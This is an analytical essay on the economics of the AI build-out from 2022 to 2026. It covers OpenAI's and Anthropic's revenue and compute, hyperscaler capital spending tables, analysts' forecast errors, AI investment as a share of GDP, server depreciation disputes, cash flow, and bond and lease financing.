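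Investors and lenders had to provide the second dollar. They did so because they expected later revenue to repay it, and each rise in sales strengthened that expectation. Revenue growth therefore increased OpenAI's spending by more than the added revenue itself. If growth disappointed investors and they provided only fifty cents for each dollar from customers, OpenAI would have to cut its spending by about a quarter, even if sales did not fall.

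Anthropic could pay for more of its expansion from sales. Its big jump in revenue came in the first quarter of 2026, before its compute bill reportedly doubled from about $3 billion that quarter to $6 billion in the second. The bill kept rising in the third. But Anthropic had signed many of its compute contracts before it knew how fast sales would grow, and investors had funded most of its earlier expansion.

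### Was ChatGPT the cause?

OpenAI and Microsoft had taken two of the most important steps in the investment surge before ChatGPT launched. According to Brockman, GPT-4 finished training "in August or so" of 2022, so the investors who paid for that run had not seen ChatGPT. OpenAI had also begun talks with Microsoft about the $10 billion investment that summer. Microsoft's preparations began even earlier, according to GeekWire's report of the 2026 trial. In an April 2022 email, Nadella compared the partnership with Microsoft's early work for IBM and wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become the next Microsoft.

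ChatGPT may still have determined whether the deal went through and how large it was. OpenAI's 2022 revenue was little more than a quarter of the $100 million target, but Microsoft went ahead anyway, a week before OpenAI started charging for ChatGPT. Microsoft may never have treated the target as a strict condition, or ChatGPT's popularity may have persuaded it to overlook the shortfall. The filings don't show which explanation is right, partly because they contain only the exhibits that Musk's lawyers chose to support his case.

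Training compute shows little sign of a change in growth rate at the end of 2022. It has grown fivefold a year since 2020, when developers had few customers. A single trend line could hide a modest acceleration, but ChatGPT clearly didn't start the growth. ChatGPT helped pay for the later part, when each training run cost many times as much as the one before and a single interested partner would have found it harder to cover the bill.

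ChatGPT more plausibly caused the boom in industry-wide spending. Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, then grew about 70 per cent a year. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure roughly quadrupled between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and early 2026. Both increases came after ChatGPT's launch. But Microsoft's investment and GPT-4 followed that launch within four months, so the dates alone can't show which of the three mattered most.

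If demand for ChatGPT had been a tenth of what it was, as Altman had expected before the launch, the product would have brought in $270 million in 2024, and OpenAI's total revenue would have been about $1.3 billion, close to its original forecast. With the same costs, OpenAI would have lost $7.4 billion instead of $5 billion, but serving far fewer users would have reduced its costs. Investors put much more than the missing $2.4 billion into AI developers over the next two years, so the lost cash alone wouldn't have stopped them. Losing the proof that ordinary people wanted the product would have mattered more to them.

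Another company might have supplied that proof. Dastin and colleagues reported that Google already had similar technology in limited tests but was holding it back for fear of harming users and its reputation. Businesses also wanted the technology. Jasper, which had used OpenAI's models to help marketers write advertisements, expected revenue of about $80 million in 2022, nearly three times OpenAI's. GPT-4 was due out within months in any case.

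Anthropic's growth provides a rough estimate that the investment surge might have come a year or two later if a developer that depended mainly on business customers had led the market. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025 to an annual rate of $9 billion, so it must have started that year at roughly $0.9 billion. OpenAI had reached that rate in August 2023, about sixteen months earlier. The delay might have been longer, because Anthropic benefited from the interest that ChatGPT had created, or shorter, because OpenAI had a head start and more computers in 2022. A delay of a year or two would have made the stall forecasts look better in 2024, but it would hardly have made them right about 2030.

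### CSET's reading of Codex

In January 2022, Lohn and Musser noticed OpenAI's move into products but drew the wrong conclusion from it. They suggested that GPT-4 had not appeared partly because it was expensive and difficult to train, and partly because OpenAI had shifted its attention from bigger models to adapting GPT-3 for "more carefully scoped, financially viable products" such as Codex, its code-writing program. They thought this shift was likely to continue.

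GPT-4 finished training seven months later. Lohn and Musser had imagined it as a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3 that would cost about $200 million and use 7,600 GPUs for a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a Microsoft cluster with 25,000 GPUs. Assembling a cluster that large takes time, so OpenAI was probably preparing the run while it was selling Codex.

Lohn and Musser had some evidence for their view. Products and training compete for the same chips in the short run, as OpenAI found when it had to use part of its training supercomputer to serve ChatGPT's users. That conflict continues. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had cancelled Sora, its video generator, because it was short of compute and had to concentrate on fewer things. OpenAI's sales in early 2022 also didn't suggest that products would soon pay for much research. But sales affect how many chips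 a company can rent the next year, which an analyst will miss by looking only at how the company divides the chips it has. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. With that much growth, OpenAI could give training a smaller share of its compute and still do far more of it.

The CSET report contained the main reason why products might favour bigger models. Lohn and Musser pointed out that adapting a general model to a new task takes far less computing than training it, so many applications can share the original investment. Suppose the general model costs $200 million and each product built on it earns $20 million a year after its own costs. One product would take ten years to repay the model, while twenty would repay it in six months. A developer with more products to sell can therefore spend more on the model they share. Lohn and Musser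 argued that sharing costs would let the field manage with fewer large training runs, but didn't consider that it could make larger runs profitable.

Their reading would have been right if customers had been content with GPT-3. A company with a successful product has reason to pay for a larger model only if that model makes the product sell better, and in January 2022 nobody could be sure that it would. Brockman told Stratechery that people who use ChatGPT in place of a search engine may still not benefit directly from a more intelligent model. Programmers benefit much more, because a better model can complete longer pieces of work without help. Writing code, which Lohn and Musser had taken as a sign of the turn away from scale, became one of the main sources of demand for the largest models. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had trained on more than 100,000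 GPUs.

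## Why the largest cloud companies kept raising their capital spending

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computers from companies that have to buy them first. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet buy many of them, and Meta builds on a similar scale, mainly for its own use. Together the four plan about $730 billion in capital spending for 2026, nearly five times what they spent in 2023.

### Capital spending from 2018 to 2026

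The table gives capital spending by calendar year, in billions of dollars.

| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 13.4 | 25.1 | 13.9 | – | – |
| 2019 | 16.9 | 23.5 | 15.1 | – | – |
| 2020 | 40.1 | 22.3 | 15.1 | under 20 | under 97 |
| 2021 | 61.1 | 24.6 | 18.6 | under 27 | under 131 |
| 2022 | 63.6 | 31.5 | 31.4 | about 29 | about 155 |
| 2023 | 52.7 | 32.3 | 27.3 | about 41 | about 154 |
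| 2024 | 83.0 | 52.5 | 37.3 | about 76 | about 248 |
| 2025 | 131.8 | 91.4 | 69.7 | 118 | 411 |
| 2026, planned | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

Up to 2025, the figures for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta are cash payments for property and equipment. The 2018 to 2024 figures come from copies of the companies' filings on Finboard, a financial data site: *AMAZON COM INC【AMZN】*, *Alphabet Inc. (GOOGL) Cash flow* and *Meta Platforms, Inc. (META) Cash flow*. Alphabet's 2025 figure comes from Stock Analysis on Net, and Meta's comes from Stockopedia's *META — Meta Platforms Cashflow Statement*.

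Microsoft's $118 billion comes from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* and includes finance leases, which work much like buying equipment with borrowed money. The 2022 to 2024 figures are calculated from the growth rates in the same review. For 2020 and 2021, the table shows the group total in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* minus the other three companies' spending. These two figures are upper limits because Vanguard's total may include a fifth company.

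The table also understates Amazon's early spending because it leaves out repayments on finance leases. Amazon repaid $9.6 billion on these leases in 2019, more than half as much as it spent in cash on property and equipment, but only $2 billion in 2024. With these repayments included, its spending grew more slowly than the table shows.

Carey's 2018 ceiling of $20 billion would not have been much better if he had based it on capital spending instead of research budgets. Alphabet's capital spending that year was $25 billion and Amazon's was $13 billion. Amazon plans to spend sixteen times its 2018 amount in 2026, so a ceiling based on any single year's accounts would soon have been out of date.

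Total capital spending was flat in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's launch. Amazon cut its spending by 17 per cent and Meta by 13 per cent, while Alphabet raised its spending by 2 per cent. Only Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, spent much more, increasing its spending by 45 per cent. Vanguard's totals also show no growth, at $159 billion in 2022 and $154 billion in 2023. Platformonomics points out that Google took more than a year after ChatGPT's launch to noticeably speed up its building, although it already had data centres around the world and experienced buyers. An analyst who looked only at the total at the end of 2023 could easily have concluded that ChatGPT had not affected spending.

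*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the companies' latest spending plans from their October 2026 earnings reports. In January, the plans totaled a little over $640 billion. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have since raised theirs by about $20 billion or less each.

Microsoft has cut its forecast for 2026 capital spending twice, neither time because it wanted less capacity. In July, it lowered the forecast from about $190 billion to $175 billion because it now assumes that its buildings last 25 years instead of 15, according to Quartz (2026). A lease usually counts as capital spending if it covers most of a building's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60 per cent of a 25-year one. CFO Dive reports that more of Microsoft's future data centre leases will therefore be left out of the capital spending figure. In October, Microsoft cut another $5 billion because outside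 suppliers delivered capacity late.

The companies have so far described their 2027 spending plans without giving figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. By the end of September, Alphabet had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026, though some of this is for inventory and energy. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027 unless the industry decides to slow down.

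### How much of the money is for AI

The companies don't publish the exact share of their capital spending that goes to AI, but Epoch AI found that executives' remarks on earnings calls broadly support the view that AI is driving the growth. The companies also define capital spending differently. Microsoft includes new finance leases and equipment it has received but not yet paid for, Meta includes repayments on its leases, and Alphabet counts only cash.

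Amazon also pays for warehouses, delivery vehicles and satellites out of the same budget. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65 per cent, of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026, and some of that went to ordinary storage and computing. Alphabet's spending is harder to divide, because it builds infrastructure for Search, YouTube, cloud customers and its Gemini models. When Google adds AI answers to its search results, the servers involved arguably count as both search and AI infrastructure.

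Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) estimates AI spending by subtracting what the American hyperscalers spent in 2022 from what they spend now and counting the whole difference as AI. Applied to the table above, this method puts AI's share of spending at 62 per cent in 2025 and 79 per cent in 2026.

For 2023, the same method wrongly puts AI spending at zero, because total capital spending did not grow. Nvidia's sales of AI chips grew very fast that year, so companies were evidently paying for AI hardware partly by spending less on other things, which the subtraction misses. The method can also overestimate AI spending, because it counts any growth in spending on warehouses or ordinary cloud services as AI.

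These errors matter less now that total spending is so much larger. AI's share in 2026 would still be 58 per cent if spending on everything else had doubled since 2022, and 89 per cent if it had halved. Goldman Sachs also checked its worldwide estimate of AI investment in 2026 against the profits of companies that supply the build-out, and against government and trade statistics. Both checks gave about $1 trillion.

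### Why a company might build too much on purpose

An executive who expects to lose far more by missing a technology than by owning idle data centres has good reason to overbuild. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company can spend $100 billion on data centres its present customers don't need. If demand for AI disappoints, it loses $60 billion after recovering $40 billion by putting them to other uses. If AI becomes essential and the company hasn't built them, it loses business worth $500 billion to rivals that have. If its rivals have held back too, being late costs only $100 billion, because its customers have nowhere better to go.

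| The company's decision | AI becomes essential and rivals have built | AI becomes essential and rivals have held back | Demand disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | no loss | no loss | loses $60 billion |
| Hold back | loses $500 billion | loses $100 billion | no loss |

Building has the lower expected loss if

chance that AI becomes essential > cost of idle data centres ÷ (cost of idle data centres + cost of missing out)

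If the rivals are building, the threshold for building is 60 ÷ 560, or about an 11 per cent chance of success. An executive who sees a 20 per cent chance should therefore build, even though the new data centres will probably be a waste of money. The expected loss is $48 billion from building and $100 billion from holding back.

If the rivals hold back, the threshold rises to 60 ÷ 160, or 37.5 per cent. An executive who puts the chance at 25 per cent will wait, but will build as soon as a competitor does. If every company reasons this way, one large announcement can lead them all to build, even though each would have a lower expected loss if none did. The pressure to build is stronger if a company that builds alone can take customers from the others. If that would bring in $100 billion of extra business, the executive in this example should build whatever the rivals do.

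The argument can justify almost any amount of spending if the imagined loss is large enough, so it doesn't show how much to build. It also assumes that the company can survive being wrong. Idle chips are a particularly bad asset to be left with because they go out of date within a few years. Alphabet said that about 65 per cent of its infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which usually have a useful life of six years. At Microsoft, about two thirds of the previous quarter's spending was on short-lived equipment, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*.

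Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in early 2025 that Meta had to spend heavily on infrastructure and chips to secure its lead in AI, according to *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise*. Microsoft's internal papers from 2019 and 2022 show a fear of falling behind Google and becoming the next IBM. On Amazon's October 2026 earnings call, chief executive Andy Jassy called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity". He said it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but that the opportunity could not be put off.

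Jassy, however, talked mostly about gains. He expects AWS to grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, and to reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue within five to ten years. He didn't justify the spending by saying that AI would soon transform the world. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence on Amazon's or Alphabet's October calls. Cotra had expected the largest sums to come from companies that believed their next model would be transformative, but Amazon and Alphabet are presenting the investment to shareholders as an ordinary, very large business opportunity.

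Google's changes to its own search engine are better evidence of a defensive motive. As chatbots became popular, Google put more AI into Search, and the popularity of the AI feature has made Search less profitable, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). A company would be unlikely to do this to its best business unless it thought users would otherwise leave. In October 2026, Alphabet reported its slowest growth in search and related advertising in five quarters but kept its spending plan. Its shares then lost nearly $500 billion in value in a day, a record fall.

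### Orders and shortages

The companies more often say they are building because customer demand exceeds their capacity. When investors asked in early 2025 whether cheap models such as DeepSeek's would reduce spending, Jassy replied that Amazon's plans reflected strong demand. Fierce Network's *Alphabet, Microsoft can’t keep up with cloud demand* reported capacity shortages at two of Amazon's competitors.

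Signed contracts support this explanation. According to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, its cloud business ended 2025 with a backlog of $240 billion in work that customers had ordered but not yet received. That backlog had grown 55 per cent in one quarter. Microsoft's backlog reached $678 billion in mid-2026, up 84 per cent in a year.

Cloud sales have risen after the increases in spending. In the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue was 103 per cent higher than a year earlier, and its operating profit had risen from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Revenue from Microsoft's Azure grew 48 per cent. There is also little sign that machines are sitting idle. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs found that GPU rental prices and its other early indicators of AI investment were near the top of their range since 2022.

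However, we can't infer why a company built its data centres from the fact that they are now full. They would be just as full if an executive had bet correctly on demand in 2024 as if the executive had waited for orders. To distinguish between the two explanations, we need cases in which they predict different behaviour.

Meta is the clearest case of a company building well ahead of sales. It had no cloud business to bring in orders, but its capital spending rose by 84 per cent in 2025, to 44 per cent of its revenue, according to Platformonomics. Some of the increase met demand from its advertising business, which needs a lot of computing. But in October 2026, Meta told investors that its new AI app, Muse, was very expensive to run and would make a profit only after revenue had grown and computing costs had fallen by a factor of ten.

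Microsoft's behaviour fits the orders explanation better than fear of rivals. In late 2024 it slowed its building, gave up data centre leases and told investors that spending would grow more slowly, while Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were speeding up. A company driven mainly by fear of its rivals would not have done that. At the time, Microsoft and OpenAI were renegotiating their agreement to let OpenAI buy capacity elsewhere, so Microsoft could count on fewer orders. Microsoft reversed its guidance a quarter later. Platformonomics treats the episode as a puzzle, so the link with OpenAI is only a plausible guess.

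The timing at Alphabet is mixed evidence that demand drove its spending. In September 2025, before the 55 per cent jump, its backlog was only about $155 billion, but it was already spending nearly three times as much as in 2023. Much of the building therefore came before the largest orders. However, the shortages that Fierce Network described came earlier still, and customers who can't get capacity may not appear in the backlog.

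Orders from ordinary businesses are stronger evidence of independent demand than orders from AI developers that the cloud companies helped to finance. Anthropic, for example, has very large cloud contracts with Amazon and Google, which are also its investors, so its orders are partly those companies' own bets on AI. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in July 2026 that the latest quarter's growth in the company's backlog came from customers other than the frontier developers.

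On this evidence, orders explain most of Microsoft's spending increases and much of the recent growth in spending at Amazon and Alphabet. The strategic argument explains Meta's increases, and probably Alphabet's decision to start early. Both explanations weaken the case for the old ceilings, because under neither does the budget depend on what a company usually spends on research.

Government support, mainly through tax, also made the expansion easier to fund, but it can't account for it. A 2025 US law let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately instead of over several years. Amazon's income tax payments fell from $12.3 billion in 2024 to $8.3 billion in 2025, although its pre-tax income rose by 42 per cent. If its payments had risen in line with income, Amazon would have paid about $9 billion more. That is less than a fifth of the increase in its capital spending that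 year, and the law mostly postpones the tax.

### What financial analysts expected

Financial analysts greatly underestimated the companies' capital spending, even though they had much better information than the forecasters of 2018 to 2022. They knew about ChatGPT, followed the companies full-time and had to look only a year ahead.

Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reports that at the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts' average estimates implied that hyperscalers' capital spending would grow by about 20 per cent that year. It grew by more than 50 per cent both times. In December 2025, the article put the average estimate for 2026 at $527 billion. That would be about 27 per cent more than the $416 billion that Platformonomics counted for 2025, including finance leases, if both counts cover the same companies.

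| Year | Growth analysts expected at the start | Growth in the four companies' spending | Spending compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 20% | about 62% | 35% higher |
| 2025 | about 20% | about 65% | 38% higher |
| 2026 | about 27% | about 75%, on October plans | 38% higher |

The analysts' 35 per cent error was much smaller than the superforecasters' error on training costs, which was at least fivefold, but it arose over a single year, and analysts made similar errors in each of the next two. Together, their growth rates for the three years implied that spending in 2026 would be 1.8 times its 2023 level, while current plans would bring it to about 4.7 times.

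The analysts underestimated spending partly because they made their estimates just before the companies announced their plans, which corrected much of the error within weeks. By early February 2026, the four companies were planning to spend around $650 billion, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). That was 23 per cent more than analysts had expected in December. Amazon's $200 billion plan was well above Wall Street's estimates (Angelo, 2026).

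The companies also underestimated their own spending. At the start of 2025, Alphabet planned to spend $75 billion and Meta $65 billion. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion, 22 per cent more than planned, and Meta spent about 11 per cent more. A forecast based on every company's plan would therefore have been too low, though by much less than 35 per cent.

Analysts also repeatedly expected growth in capital spending to slow soon. In December 2025 they thought annual growth would fall from 75 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 25 per cent by the end of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies spent 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

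A forecast that assumed growth would continue was much more accurate. In early 2026, Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* calculated that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and the smaller Oracle would spend $770 billion that year if the trend since GPT-4 held. By August, analysts had raised their estimate for the hyperscalers to $794 billion.

Epoch AI began its trend in the second quarter of 2023, when spending was low, which makes this method look better. Extending the four companies' average growth from 2022 to 2025 instead, about 38 per cent a year, gives $569 billion for 2026, which is only slightly closer than the analysts' $527 billion.

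Doubts about profit may have made analysts more cautious. In July 2024, Bloomberg's *Goldman Strategists Say Big Tech’s AI Splurge Worries Investors* reported growing concern that the companies were spending too much on AI. That concern may yet prove justified, but it did not reliably predict what executives would do. A company may keep building for the strategic reasons described above even if its executives share investors' doubts about the return.

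After the 2024 results, Synergy Research Group's *Accelerated Growth of Digital Services Driving Hyperscale Operators to New Highs* defended the spending as still modest relative to revenue, at barely over 12 per cent for the large operators it tracks. That ratio soon changed. The next year, capital spending was 39 per cent of revenue at Microsoft and 44 per cent at Meta.

Longer-range forecasts have also been too low. After the 2024 results, the market research firm Dell'Oro predicted that worldwide spending on data centres would grow by 21 per cent a year and pass $1 trillion by 2029. Goldman Sachs's count of AI investment alone reaches that sum in 2026, although it includes some spending outside data centres.

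The estimates that Vanguard collected now show capital spending of about $1.1 trillion in 2027, followed by three years of almost no growth. The predicted slowdown resembles those that Cotra and the superforecasters expected after their first target dates. The prediction may be right, since spending of this size has to strain the companies' finances eventually. But analysts also predicted sharp slowdowns for 2025 and 2026 that didn't happen, so their latest prediction is weak evidence by itself.

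Analysts' forecasts of capital spending have recently been too high for one company, Microsoft. It spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while analysts had expected $50.67 billion, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Late deliveries probably explain some of the gap, so it doesn't clearly show a fall in demand.

Analysts who knew about ChatGPT expected spending to rise, but they still expected growth to return quickly to a more normal rate. Their record weakens one excuse for the earlier forecasters, that nobody could have predicted the surge without knowing about ChatGPT.

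### AI spending as a share of GDP

Investment in AI has now passed 1 per cent of GDP, which Carey and Cotra used as a limit for one project or training run, but the current figures cover a whole industry.

| Spending | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project or Apollo, most expensive year | 0.4% each |
| AI capital spending, late 2025 | 0.8% |
| AI investment in the United States, 2026 | 1.8% |
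| The same, forecast for 2027 | 2.5% |
| The same, forecast for 2028 | 2.8% |
| Most expensive known training run | less than 0.01% |

The AI figures come from Goldman Sachs. The rise from 0.8 to 1.8 per cent of GDP is partly real and partly due to a change of method, because the August 2026 estimate adds private companies and many smaller public ones. That estimate also excludes what American companies build abroad, and puts AI investment within the United States at $581 billion in 2026. The usual total for the hyperscalers, $794 billion, would be about 2.5 per cent of GDP, but some of that money pays for buildings in other countries or has nothing to do with AI.

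AI's share is much smaller when only spending above the earlier trend is counted. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* estimated that spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment had made American GDP 0.2 to 0.3 per cent larger in the second quarter of 2025 than it would have been on that trend. It put the full effect at about 0.6 per cent, because the official statistics were probably missing some of the five largest companies' investment.

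None of these shares is directly comparable to the 1 per cent limit. The 1.8 per cent covers spending by many companies, most of which compete with one another. The money pays for buildings and machines that will last for years and run many jobs, including answering customers' questions, while the cost of a training run includes only the share of that equipment the run uses up. The companies also expect to earn the money back, unlike the governments that funded the atomic bomb and the moon landings.

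The industry could therefore invest several per cent of GDP without any single training run coming close to the limit. One per cent of American GDP is now about $320 billion, so even a $10 billion run, the most that Amodei expected for 2026, would cost only 0.03 per cent of GDP.

Private investment in a single technology has often exceeded the limit of about 1 per cent of GDP that the Manhattan Project and Apollo might suggest. It was always a better comparison for AI than those government programmes, because it also depended on customers. Goldman Sachs found that earlier build-outs of widely useful technologies peaked at 2 to 5 per cent of GDP. In December 2025, it calculated that hyperscalers would have to spend $700 billion in 2026 to match the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, and their plans now exceed that.

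## Paying for data centres from cash flow and debt

Carey judged what Amazon and Google could spend on AI by their research budgets, which leave out most of the price of a data centre. A company deducts research spending from profit in the year it spends the money, but deducts the price of a server gradually, as depreciation, over the years it expects to use the server.

Suppose a company would make a profit of $40 billion this year before any AI spending, and then spends $60 billion on AI.

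| What the $60 billion pays for | Charge this year | Profit this year |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $60 billion | loss of $20 billion |
| Servers kept for three years | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Servers kept for five years | $12 billion | $28 billion |
| Servers kept for six years | $10 billion | $30 billion |

The company pays $60 billion in cash in every case. If its researchers use the servers, the research budget includes the depreciation, which over a six-year life is only a sixth of the price each year.

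Reported profits have therefore held up well during the expansion. According to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 but charged only $8.4 billion of depreciation. For the first quarter, Meta (2026) reported $19 billion of such purchases and $5.7 billion of depreciation. Meta also had $61 billion of unfinished data centres and other construction, and depreciation starts only when a building or machine is ready for use.

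Depreciation catches up with spending once spending stops growing. If a company doubles its spending every year and depreciates what it buys over six years, its annual depreciation is about a third of its current spending. If it then holds spending steady, depreciation triples over the next five years. Much of the cost of the present expansion will therefore reduce profits in the late 2020s, even if the companies build no faster than they do now.

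### The dispute over service lives

Executives estimate how long their servers will last, and most have raised their estimates. The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech’s Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings* lists the changes. Alphabet and Microsoft used three years in 2020 and now use six. Amazon went from four years to six by 2024, then back to five in 2025. Meta moved to five and a half years in January 2025 and expected the change to cut its depreciation that year by $2.9 billion.

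Amazon and Meta changed the assumed service life of their servers in opposite directions within weeks, although they were buying similar equipment. Amazon shortened it for only some of its servers, citing the faster pace of AI development. Friedman puts the cost to Amazon's operating income at $700 million, and takes the episode as evidence that service life is a management choice rather than an engineering fact. In July 2024, an accounting analyst had already argued in the newsletter thedig that a six-year life might prove too long as data centres moved from ordinary processors to GPUs.

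Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the American housing market before 2008, thinks companies really replace this hardware every two to three years. He estimated that depreciating it over that period would reduce the big cloud companies' reported earnings by more than $176 billion over several years from 2026, according to the National Law Review. That is about a quarter of what the four largest builders plan to spend in 2026. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because they have seen how long the chips stay useful.

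A critic interviewed by Fortune (2025) gave GPUs an even shorter economic life than Burry did, one or two years, because Nvidia now releases new chips every year. He dismissed the continuing demand for the H100, then three years old, because he said a few companies were using investors' money to sell computing below cost. But Goldman Sachs still found GPU rental prices near the top of their range in August 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a life of one or two years. The prices are weaker evidence against Burry's longer estimate, because a shortage can keep old chips in use for longer than usual.

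The accounting change alone has had a modest effect. iTiger's *Are Tech Giants Using AI Chip Depreciation as a Financial Trick?* calculates that assuming longer server lives reduced Meta's depreciation expense by $2.3 billion in the first nine months of 2025, when its pre-tax profit was more than $60 billion. If chips wear out or become obsolete sooner than assumed, the companies will have to replace them more often, which would matter much more than restated profits. Maintaining a $60 billion fleet requires $10 billion of new servers a year if they last six years, and $20 billion if they last three.

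### Cash flow and share buybacks

Cash limits a company's spending more strictly than profit does. Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in after its running costs, interest and taxes. Free cash flow is what remains after capital spending, and the company can return it to shareholders or save it.

ICICI Bank estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent a little over a third of their operating cash flow on capital investment from 2018 to 2021, and 45 per cent from 2022 to 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Reverse Crowding Out* (2026). The bank projects that the share will rise to 90 per cent in 2026 and 104 per cent in 2027.

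Meta's accounts show that the rise was uneven. The yearly figures come from copies of its filings on edgar.tools, and those for the latest quarter come from results Meta (2026) published in October.

| Period | Operating cash flow | Share spent on capital investment |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $57.7 billion | 32% |
| 2022 | $50.5 billion | 62% |
| 2023 | $71.1 billion | 38% |
| 2024 | $91.3 billion | 41% |
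| 2025 | $115.8 billion | 60% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $32.8 billion | 106% |

Meta put as large a share of its cash flow into capital spending in 2022 as in 2025. Its cash flow more than doubled between those years, so it could more than double its capital spending without straining its finances further. Capital spending did not exceed cash flow until 2026.

Amazon's capital spending also exceeded its operating cash flow. In the twelve months to September 2026, it had operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion (Amazon, 2026), so capital spending was about 125 per cent of operating cash flow, up from 89 per cent a year earlier.

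Rijo calculates that Alphabet spent 121 per cent of its operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. That figure overstates the strain, because inventory, tax payments, unpaid customer bills and similar items also absorbed $17.4 billion of cash. Over the first nine months of the year, the figure was 104 per cent.

As the margin shrank, the companies stopped buying back shares. Buybacks return money to shareholders, and a company can stop them without breaking any contract. Meta spent $12.8 billion on them in the first quarter of 2025 and nothing in the same quarter of 2026. The saving was twice the increase in its spending on property and equipment between those two quarters.

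Alphabet stopped its buybacks too and began selling new shares. It raised nearly $50 billion this way in the first half of 2026, according to CFi.CN's *AI热潮下科技巨头狂借债近2000亿美元* (2026), and $12.4 billion in the third quarter. Few observers expected this. In January 2026, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), had suggested in *Financing the AI boom* (2026) that selling shares might be too slow and expensive a way to pay for data centres.

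Alphabet also sold about $80 billion of bonds in those nine months, bringing the total it raised to more than $140 billion. Its capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow by only about $5 billion, so most of the money must have gone to other purposes, such as repaying older debts, buying stakes in other companies or building up cash. Alphabet will soon need some of it for capital spending, because meeting its plan for 2026 requires spending between $63 billion and $73 billion in the fourth quarter, at least $20 billion more than its operating cash flow in the third.

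### Bonds

A bond is a loan that a company divides into pieces and sells to investors. Large technology companies needed to sell few bonds until recently, and *The Straits Times* described the industry's borrowing in 2024 as "next to nothing".

| Period | Companies | Bonds sold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | the five hyperscalers, including Oracle | over $100 billion | BIS |
| January to early August 2026 | the same without Microsoft | about $194 billion | CFi.CN |
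| January to 4 November 2026 | all five | over $370 billion | Reuters |

The 2025 figure comes from BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) and the latest from Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* (2026). The five companies accounted for about a fifth of all bonds sold in 2026 by American companies with good credit ratings. In October, ICICI Bank still expected them to borrow only $220 billion to $250 billion over the whole year. Different ways of counting may explain some of the gap, but forecasts of borrowing seem to have become too low as quickly as forecasts of capital spending did.

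Lenders have raised the interest rates they charge. *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Meta has had to pay more than 7 per cent a year on some of its debt. Companies usually sell fewer bonds when rates rise, but Vossos (2026) found in *AI issuers upend debt market safety valve as borrowing costs rise* that sales and rates had risen together in 2026. Hans Mikkelsen, a credit strategist at TD Securities, called the new bonds "price-insensitive" supply.

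Interest is a small part of the cost of a data centre. A company that borrows $60 billion at 6 per cent to buy servers that last six years has first-year costs of $10 billion in depreciation and $3.6 billion in interest, or $13.6 billion in total. At 7 per cent, the total rises by $0.6 billion, or about 4 per cent. An executive who expects the servers to earn much more than they cost, or who fears losing customers to a rival, has little reason to cancel the order over that increase.

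ICICI Bank also warned that AI companies are competing with the US government for long-term loans. They are, but much less than the bank's comparison suggests. It compared about $500 billion of AI debt with the $424 billion that the Treasury raised, net of repayments, in 20- to 30-year bonds in 2025. But the $500 billion is roughly the bank's estimate for AI debt of all maturities, and it classed only 23 per cent of the hyperscalers' bonds as very long-term. If that share holds for all AI debt, the comparable sum is about $115 billion, roughly a quarter of the Treasury's.

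### Leases and the Hyperion campus

A company can also rent a data centre that somebody else builds. By March 2026, Meta had signed $182.9 billion of leases that had not yet begun, three times the value of its bonds. A lease appears as a debt on the balance sheet only when it begins, so most people who skipped the notes to Meta's accounts would have missed these commitments.

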